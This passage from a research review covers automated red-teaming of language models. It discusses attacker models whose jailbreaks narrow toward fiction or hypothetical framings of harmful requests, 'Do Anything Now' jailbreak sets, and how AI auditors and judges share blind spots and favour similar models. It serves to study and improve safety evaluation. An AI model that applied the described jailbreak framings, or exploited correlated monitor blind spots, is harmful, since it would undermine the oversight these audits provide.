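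The training method also mattered. The score was 5.2% when the teachers only chose between answers and the students learned through DPO. BiasScope's retraining also used DPO, but its teacher wrote some of the training text, so the 5.2% is not a direct estimate for BiasScope.

These experiments concern general chatbot quality rather than searches for faults. But a developer could easily recreate the conditions by using the same teacher both to write example answers for repairing a chatbot and to judge whether the repair worked. The repaired chatbot might score better partly because it now writes more like the teacher. Objective answer keys, like those in JudgeBench, would prevent this.

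### How an attacker comes to repeat itself

Some developers automate the cycle of finding and repairing faults, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. If the attacker settles on a few methods, the defender trains against only those, and a falling attack success rate may then be weak evidence that the defender can resist other attacks.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced their best defender's failure rate on HarmBench from 18.8% to 4.7%. The rate fell proportionally less, from 39.3% to 24.0%, on a collection of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which were unlike the attacks in training. Their attacker had settled on a narrow set of ways to frame its requests, which they suggest may explain the defender's remaining weakness. They did not test this by training a defender against more varied attacks.

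Two studies from November 2026 examined the narrowing itself. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a Qwen2.5-14B attacker against Microsoft's Phi-4-mini in three separate runs. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours, and a classifier marked each as a success or failure. The update then depended on how an attack did relative to the other 15:

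weight = (result − average result of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If only one attack in 16 succeeds, it gets a weight of about 3.9, and each failure gets −0.26. Training therefore pushes the attacker strongly toward whatever worked, and the formula does not reward a different approach.

Tava measured diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same behaviour, divided by that distance before training. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, this ratio had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. Meanwhile, the share of behaviours for which the first attack worked rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end.

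The attacks also grew longer, and long texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length gave diversity values of 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so length explains some of the decline but probably not all of it. Tava decided to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the final figures somewhat less reliable. All three runs used the same method, so they couldn't show whether training the defender had caused the narrowing.

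The second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared the same method with two variations, one that kept the defender fixed and one that halved the attacker's learning rate.

| Version | Diversity after 12 updates | Diversity after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Both models learn | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Fixed defender | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Both learn, attacker at half rate | 0.995 | 0.705 |

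Diversity fell even when the defender never changed, so the narrowing doesn't require the two models to learn together. A changing defender seemed to delay it by about six updates. GPT-Red's developers also saw that their attackers tended to narrow when they trained alone. Tava examined six possible causes.

| Possible cause | Main evidence | Tava's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The defender learns to block other attacks | Diversity also fell with a fixed defender | Not required |
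| Some kinds of attack work better than others | Attacks resembling earlier successes did 10 to 15 points better | Present in all versions, source unknown |
| The reward reinforces what worked | Successes were more alike than attacks in general at all 72 updates in the earlier runs | Consistent with the data, causal link untested |
| Each update uses at most 512 attacks | The chosen attacks were as varied as the rest | Ruled out |
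| A few updates are very large | Diversity still fell by 30% when updates stayed small | Ruled out as the main cause |
| The measure responds to length | Adjusting for length raised diversity by 0.05 to 0.14 | Explains part of the decline |

The second and third causes could work together. Some attacks succeed more often, and the reward makes the attacker write more attacks like them. By the end of the main run, 83% to 88% of its training attacks began with the same four words. Testing this explanation directly would require changing the reward and seeing whether the attacks still became so similar.

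Each version ran only once, so luck could account for some of the differences. The main version and the fixed-defender version had identical settings for the first two updates, yet their diversity differed by 0.16 at that point. The defender also received little training at each update, and by the end, well over half of the attacks in training still worked against it. A defender that learned faster might affect the attacker differently.

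It is also unclear why some attacks worked better. They may exploit a real weakness in Phi-4-mini, or the classifier may wrongly count certain kinds of reply as harmful. No person checked the classifier's decisions. If the classifier was wrong, the defender would have trained on false findings.

### Following one bias all the way

None of these six papers follows one teacher's bias from the first list of candidates through a benchmark and a repaired model to the next search. Li and colleagues come closest with their second generation of students, but they tracked a judge's preferences among answers rather than a fault that a teacher had missed.

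An overlooked fault could plausibly survive the whole cycle, but how often depends on why the teacher missed it. If the teacher has an independent 10% chance of proposing the fault in each search, five searches would give it a 41% chance of doing so at least once (1 − 0.9⁵). If it has no chance of proposing the fault, even a hundred searches would not help, and each repair could make the target look safer while leaving the fault in place.

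Researchers could test whether faults the teacher model overlooks persist through benchmarking and retraining by planting two faults in a target model, one that the teacher usually proposes looking for and one that it usually doesn't. The teacher would search for faults, build a benchmark and write the training data, and the researchers would then measure both planted faults directly in the repaired model. If the benchmark score improved but the second fault remained, the teacher's initial omission would have carried through to the repaired model.

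## What a comparison across teachers can show

The most direct way to find out how much a report depends on its teacher is to run the same search with several teachers and compare the results. Lai and colleagues did this with three teachers but didn't publish the lists of faults they found. A fuller comparison would show which faults each teacher proposed, whether other teachers' tests confirmed them, and how much each teacher's list changed when the search was repeated.

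### Changing one job at a time

If a developer replaces the proposer, the test writer and the judge at once and the report changes, any of the three could be the cause. In 2025, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with their own internal safety evaluations. The two sets of tests differed in scenarios, methods, scoring and who ran them, so nobody can trace a difference in the results to any one of these.

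A controlled comparison keeps the target, source material, prompts and budget the same for every teacher model. Each teacher proposes faults several times, with different random seeds. A researcher pools the proposals and removes any sign of which teacher made them. Each teacher then writes tests for every fault in the pool, including those it didn't propose, along with placebo rewrites that measure the effect of its style. The target answers all the tests. If the scoring needs a judge, each teacher scores the same saved answers, so the researcher can change the judge without running the target again.

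A fixed budget can mean that each teacher gets the same number of candidates or the same amount of money. Comparing equal numbers of candidates shows which teacher generates better ones. If spending is equal instead, a cheaper teacher can make up for weaker candidates by generating more of them. These two comparisons could rank the teachers differently, so researchers should say which they used.

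In an audit like Petri's, the auditor writes each message after reading the target's last reply, so writing the tests is harder to separate from running them. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) treats every pairing of auditor and target as a separate condition, because both shape the conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audited Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, so Grok audited itself in one of the four pairings. The final judges came from three other companies, which reduced the risk that a judge would favour its own company's model.

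Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, varied all three models in an audit while keeping the scenarios fixed. Their auditors, targets and judges were Qwen3.5 models of different sizes. Each target came in a normal version and a version stripped of its tendency to refuse. The auditor questioned the target on eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios, and the judge's verdicts produced a score from 0 to 100. Every combination ran ten times. To compare the three roles, the researchers calculated

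partial η² = variation due to the role / (variation due to the role + unexplained variation)

Each role has its own denominator, so the values needn't add up to 1.

| Role | All targets | Normal targets only |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The target mattered most in both analyses, which supports the view that results mainly describe the tested model. However, half the targets in the first column were deliberately unsafe, which was bound to cause large differences between targets. Among the normal targets, the auditor mattered nearly as much as the target. The auditors also came from a single model family, and auditors with different training might have changed the scores more. Since the scenarios were fixed, the experiment couldn't show whether different auditors would have tested for different faults.

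A stronger auditor didn't always make the targets easier to compare. When GPT-5 was the auditor, it pushed the scores of all the normal targets so low that they were hard to tell apart. Developers may therefore need a weaker auditor for ranking several targets than for finding as many faults as possible.

Changing the judge affects comparisons between models less, because a judge that is strict with one model tends to be strict with the others. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used two judges from different families to measure how retraining changed models' behaviour. They calculated the change separately for each judge and averaged the two results, so they didn't have to assume that the judges used the scale in the same way.

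### Separating the teacher from chance

Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline reported one ethnicity bias in only two of five runs with the same teacher. If two teachers each had a 40% chance of reporting that bias, and each was run once, their results would differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), even though neither was better at finding it.

*EAIR* (2026) had several models audit the same 100 records of AI agents working together on business tasks, 44 of which contained a planted fault. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.20 agreed on only 49 of the 100. But each model audited the records once, so the comparison doesn't show how often either would have agreed with itself on a second audit.

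In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models each make 100 attempts to break into the same deliberately vulnerable server. The target was ordinary software rather than a language model, but the experiment shows how repeated runs help in comparing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded fully in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B in 25. With 100 runs, the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about ten points, so the data clearly separate Gemini from Qwen but not Claude from GPT-4o-mini.

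Even this ranking depends on whether interrupted runs count as failures. An outage at Anthropic cut short all 39 of Claude's unsuccessful runs, which an earlier draft of the study had recorded as refusals. Claude succeeded in every other run, so leaving out the interrupted ones would move it from second place to first. Erdem's program also left Claude at a higher temperature than the other models, which makes output more random. These differences in conditions make the comparison unfair, even though all the models attacked the same target.

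Gautam and colleagues consider ten runs enough for their audits, but ten runs can reveal only a large difference between two auditors, not a difference of one or two points. For normal targets, the score from a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on average, and the nine-run average differed by only 0.9. The second gap would be small in any case, because the ten-run average includes those nine runs. If the runs vary independently, the same figures imply that a ten-run average typically lies about 2.8 points from the average of a very long series.

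When the result is a list of faults, researchers can compare the overlap between two teachers with the overlap between two runs of the same teacher. Suppose two runs of teacher A share 60% of their findings. If a run of A and a run of teacher B also share about 60%, changing the teacher made no visible difference. An overlap of only 30% would show a difference. Without the repeated runs of A, a reader can't interpret either figure for A and B.

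### Reading the results

The following invented example shows three candidate biases in a grading model. Each figure is the rise in the error rate, in percentage points, minus the rise caused by the same writer's placebo rewrites. The margin of error is about 1.5 points.

| Candidate | Proposed by | A's tests | B's tests | C's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers longer answers | A, B and C | 8.1 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
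| Prefers formal wording | A | 6.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Prefers answers that cite an authority | B | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

The preference for longer answers appears whichever teacher writes the tests, so a quirk of one teacher can't explain it. The placebo rewrites also make general polish an unlikely cause. The teachers could still share a more specific habit, such as adding examples whenever they lengthen an answer, and the target might be responding to the examples. That explanation would become much less likely if tests written by humans showed the same effect.

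The preference for formal wording appears only in A's tests. A may have changed something else along with the formality, which would make the finding an artefact, or B and C may have failed to make the answers more formal. Readers who don't know the purpose of each rewrite can test the second explanation by rating how formal it is. If B's and C's rewrites are as formal as A's and the target shows no preference for them, A's result is probably an artefact. If they are less formal, the question remains open until someone writes better tests.

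Only B hypothesized the preference for cited authorities, but tests from all three writers confirm it. This is the most useful result for a developer, because a report from A or C alone would have missed a real fault.

*Gym-Anything* (2026) includes a small example of this pattern from software testing. One model built practice tasks for AI agents, then both it and a different model audited the five tasks for an analytics program. Both noticed that three tasks relied on data that nobody had loaded. Only the different model noticed that one task gave the wrong location for a file, along with two further problems. Anyone can confirm the wrong location in the setup script, so this finding doesn't depend on which model made it. But a second audit by the original model might also have caught it, so the example doesn't prove that the auditor had to be a different model.

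Agreement can even reveal a fault that researchers didn't plant. In *EAIR*, every auditor model that used the full report format flagged records from one workflow that were supposed to contain no planted fault. The researchers traced this to the workflow, which lost track of where its information came from. If only one auditor had flagged those records, the findings would have been easier to dismiss as false alarms.

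If two judges score the same saved answers differently, the tests and the target's behaviour are identical, so the judges must disagree about what counts as a failure or whether one occurred. More tests won't resolve the disagreement, but a clearer definition of failure or a human reading of the disputed answers might.

### Matching findings with different names

Before researchers can count the findings that teachers share, they have to decide which findings are the same. Matching them by name is unreliable because one name can cover different biases, as with BiasScope's two kinds of "action bias".

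The teachers' test cases are a better check of whether two reported biases are the same. Suppose teacher A reports an "elaboration bias" and teacher B a "completeness bias", and each has written pairs of answers in which one answer is rewritten to show more of the named feature. A reader who knows neither name uses B's definition to decide which answer in each of A's pairs fits it better, then does the same with A's definition and B's pairs. If the reader picks the rewritten answer nearly every time in both sets, the two definitions describe the same change. If A's definition works on B's pairs but B's doesn't work on A's, completeness is probably a special case of elaboration.

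The target's answers can confirm the match. A writer could make some answers more complete but no more elaborate. If these no longer mislead the target, elaboration probably explains both findings. If they still do, completeness is a separate weakness, and a repair aimed only at elaboration would not fix it.

Software defects can be grouped by a simpler rule. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, had five models look for errors in benchmarks, such as instructions that name the wrong data file, and told the models to merge findings that a single repair would fix. This rule is harder to apply to a language model's biases, because repairing one usually means retraining the model, which can change several behaviours at once.

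After matching the findings, researchers can report the overlap as the number of shared findings divided by the number of different findings. If teacher A finds 20 faults, teacher B finds 15 and 10 are shared, then

overlap = 10 / (20 + 15 − 10) = 40%

This figure cannot reach 100% when the lists differ in length. Even if all nine of GPT-OSS-20B's biases for Llama had been among GPT-OSS-120B's nineteen, the overlap would have been only 47%. It helps to report also what share of each list the other teacher found. In the example, B found half of A's faults, and A found two-thirds of B's.

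Overlap also depends on the threshold for reporting a fault. If the threshold is 4.2 points, a bias that raises errors by 4.3 points in A's tests and 4.1 in B's will be reported only for A, which looks like a disagreement. A table of effect sizes would show that the two results were almost the same.

When both teachers flag most of the cases, their overlap can be high by chance. In *SWE-Trail* (2026), two AI auditors independently examined 43 pairs of coding-agent runs and looked for decisions worth comparing. One auditor found a suitable decision in 31 pairs and the other in 26. They agreed on 20 pairs, or 54% of the 37 that at least one of them picked. But if they had picked 31 and 26 pairs at random, they would have shared about 19 (31 × 26 / 43).

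Cohen's kappa, which *CUAAudit* (2026) uses to compare AI auditors, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The *SWE-Trail* auditors both accepted 20 pairs and both rejected 6, so they agreed on 26 of 43, or 60%. Given how often each auditor accepted pairs, they would agree on 55% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.13.

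Kappa requires a fixed set of cases, including those that neither teacher flagged. Open-ended proposals have no such set, because nobody can count the faults that no teacher proposed. Researchers can calculate kappa only after pooling the proposed faults and having every teacher test all of them.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't seen, can also estimate how many faults two teachers both missed. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many in a second catch carry the mark.

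In the example above, B found 10 of A's 20 faults, or half. If B is just as good at finding the faults that A missed, then B's 15 faults are half of the total, which must be 30:

estimated total = A's findings × B's findings / shared findings = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two teachers have found 25 different faults out of an estimated 30, so about five remain. A standard correction for small numbers lowers the estimate to 29.5, with a 95% interval of about 23 to 36, although the total can't be below the 25 already found.

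Now suppose the target has 60 faults, 30 of which neither teacher can propose. The teachers search the other 30 as before and find 20 and 15, with 10 in common, so the estimate is still 30. The whole interval is far below 60, and the two lists contain no sign of the error. The method estimates only the number of faults that both teachers can propose.

The estimate can be far too low even when each teacher has some chance of finding every fault. Suppose there are 100 faults, 20 obvious and 80 subtle, and each teacher has a 90% chance of finding an obvious fault and a 5% chance of finding a subtle one. On average, each will find 22 faults, and they will have about 16 in common, nearly all of them obvious. The estimate is again about 30, less than a third of the true number.

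Teachers that search different areas cause the opposite error. If A looks mostly for style faults and B for reasoning faults, they will share few findings even if each is thorough, and the estimate will be too high. When the teachers are more likely to resemble each other than to specialise, the estimate is best read as a rough lower bound.

Matching errors also change the estimate. If a researcher recognises only six of the ten shared findings because the others have different names, the estimate rises from 30 to 50. If the researcher wrongly matches two extra pairs, it falls to 25.

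*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture where the true total was known. It estimated the number of AI agent actions, rather than faults, that several incomplete logs had all missed. In a live experiment with three kinds of log, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 valid runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical reasons. If all of those were counted as failures, it would be uncertain whether the method met the study's 90% standard.

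The success depended on one log that recorded the system's final state. Without it, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The other two logs lost records at the same times, so each revealed little about what the other had missed. Teachers with similar training could likewise miss the same faults. A list of faults from human testers or a statistical search might therefore improve the estimate more than a list from another language model.

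In Theodoro's simulations, the failure was easy to miss. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't reveal, the share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals hardly widened. Matching records by their descriptions instead of by exact identification numbers cut the share to 89% in one environment and 40% in another. A comparison of teachers always faces this matching problem, because faults don't have identification numbers.

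Researchers can check the estimate against known faults. Tu and colleagues had five models audit 50 bioinformatics tasks in which experts had independently identified 24 issues. The best single model found 13 of these, and the five together found 20. An estimate based on the models' lists alone should account for the four that all five missed. When the target is a language model, researchers could plant faults and run the same check, provided that people choose the faults without consulting the teachers.

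### How independent different models are

Capture-recapture estimates and conclusions drawn from agreement between teachers both depend on how independently the teachers search. Models from different companies may share much of their training text, and some companies train on other models' output. Most of the evidence on this comes from questions with known answers, so it applies more directly to judging faults than to proposing them.

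Raw agreement is a misleading measure here. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA to correct for accuracy. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa but a different calculation of chance agreement. For questions with m options,

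chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. The first part is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. Observed agreement is the average chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities.

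Suppose two models agree on 75% of four-option questions. If each is 80% accurate, chance agreement is about 65% and CAPA is 0.28. If each is 60% accurate, chance agreement is about 41% and CAPA is 0.57. The less accurate pair must share many more mistakes to agree as often.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The measure can't show why, since a plausible wrong option may mislead two models that have nothing else in common. The researchers checked whether harder questions explained the trend and found that difficulty made only a small difference.

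Similarity also affected judging. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A judge from another company may therefore still miss the teacher's mistakes.

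*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong.

| Data | Models | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models can easily agree more often than random guessing would predict, because test writers choose wrong options that look plausible. Comparing pairs of models is more useful for choosing teachers. On HELM, coming from the same company raised agreement by only about two percentage points, after allowing for accuracy. On the Hugging Face data, it raised agreement by about seven points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about eight. Choosing teachers from different companies reduces the similarity, but much of it remains.

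Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well resumes fitted job descriptions, a task closer to bias discovery. The models' ratings tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction. This could mean the models share biases, but an odd human rating would also make every model appear wrong in the same way.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, translated correlated errors into a number of independent opinions. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r,

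effective number of judges = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more such judges could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine judges agreed unanimously, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

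Kohli's study treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and included items chosen because people disagreed on them. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But the same calculation also gave about two effective judges on other tasks, including one where the panel was right 93% of the time. If several AI judges approve a target's answer, a developer shouldn't treat each approval as independent evidence.

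A newer result shows that a vote is a poor way to combine teachers, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%, but that is useful only if there is a way to recognise the right answer, and fifteen random guessers would do about as well on four-option questions.

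In fault-finding, validation can often test each candidate against the target. A developer should therefore test every fault that any teacher proposes, as Tu and colleagues did in effect when they combined five models' findings. Requiring a majority of teachers to propose a fault would, like SILENCER's weighting, work against the ideas that make another teacher worth adding.

Proposing faults is an open-ended task, and the evidence on whether different models produce the same ideas in such tasks is less settled. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses per request from each model. The average embedding similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight models on average.

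Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look alike. Even answers that expressed different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The result of eight models lies between the one that complete separation would have produced and the roughly 22 that complete mixing would have produced. Jiang and colleagues' response pairs did exceed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But that comparison uses repeated answers by the same model, so it is better evidence that a model repeats itself than that models resemble one another.

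Schaeffer and colleagues' own count of ideas is more relevant to teachers. They asked 15 models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. People have made the same comparison since antiquity, and the study has no human responses, so it doesn't prove that models are less varied than people. But fifteen teachers that all start with the same idea will add less to a search than fifteen that start with different ones.

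Across twelve topics, prompts that asked for startling or unusual metaphors reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%, but didn't significantly increase the number of different ideas. If fault proposals behave the same way, a better prompt may make a teacher repeat its most common candidates less often without producing many new ones.

None of these studies asked models to propose faults in another model, so the size of the shared blind spot is unknown. But their results do make agreement between teachers weaker evidence that a bias is absent. If one teacher doesn't propose a bias, learning that a second teacher didn't either adds little evidence. Disagreement is often more informative, because when one teacher proposes a fault and the others' tests confirm it, the others' lists must have been incomplete.

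### What a comparison costs

The cost depends mainly on how much work the researchers repeat. Tu and colleagues audited 50 complex tasks with all five models for less than $15. Their auditors only had to read each task's files, which didn't require running a target thousands of times.

Conversations use more tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. An audit with Gautam and colleagues' tool used about 422,000 tokens, and a Petri run under similar conditions used about 717,000. In their tool, the target accounted for 48% of the tokens, the auditor for 34% and the judge for 18%. Comparing three auditors and three judges on one target, with ten runs of each combination, would take about 38 million tokens if every combination generated new conversations. Having all three judges score the same saved conversations would reduce this to about 17 million.

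Rewriting accounts for most of the expense of a pipeline like BiasScope's. If one teacher proposes 20 candidates, testing them on 620 pairs takes 12,400 rewrites and as many verdicts from the target. If three teachers propose a combined pool of 45 candidates, and each teacher writes tests for all 45 plus one set of placebos, the total rises to 85,560 rewrites, about seven times as many. Repeating the proposal stage with new seeds adds little by comparison, since candidates already in the pool need no new tests.

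A developer who can't run the full design can have a second teacher rewrite the tests for only the reported faults. For a report with fourteen faults, this takes 8,680 rewrites, plus 620 for the placebo, and will expose findings that depend on the first teacher's writing. It won't find faults the first teacher didn't propose. To look for those without running the full design, the developer can get a list of candidates from another teacher or from people and test only the new ones.
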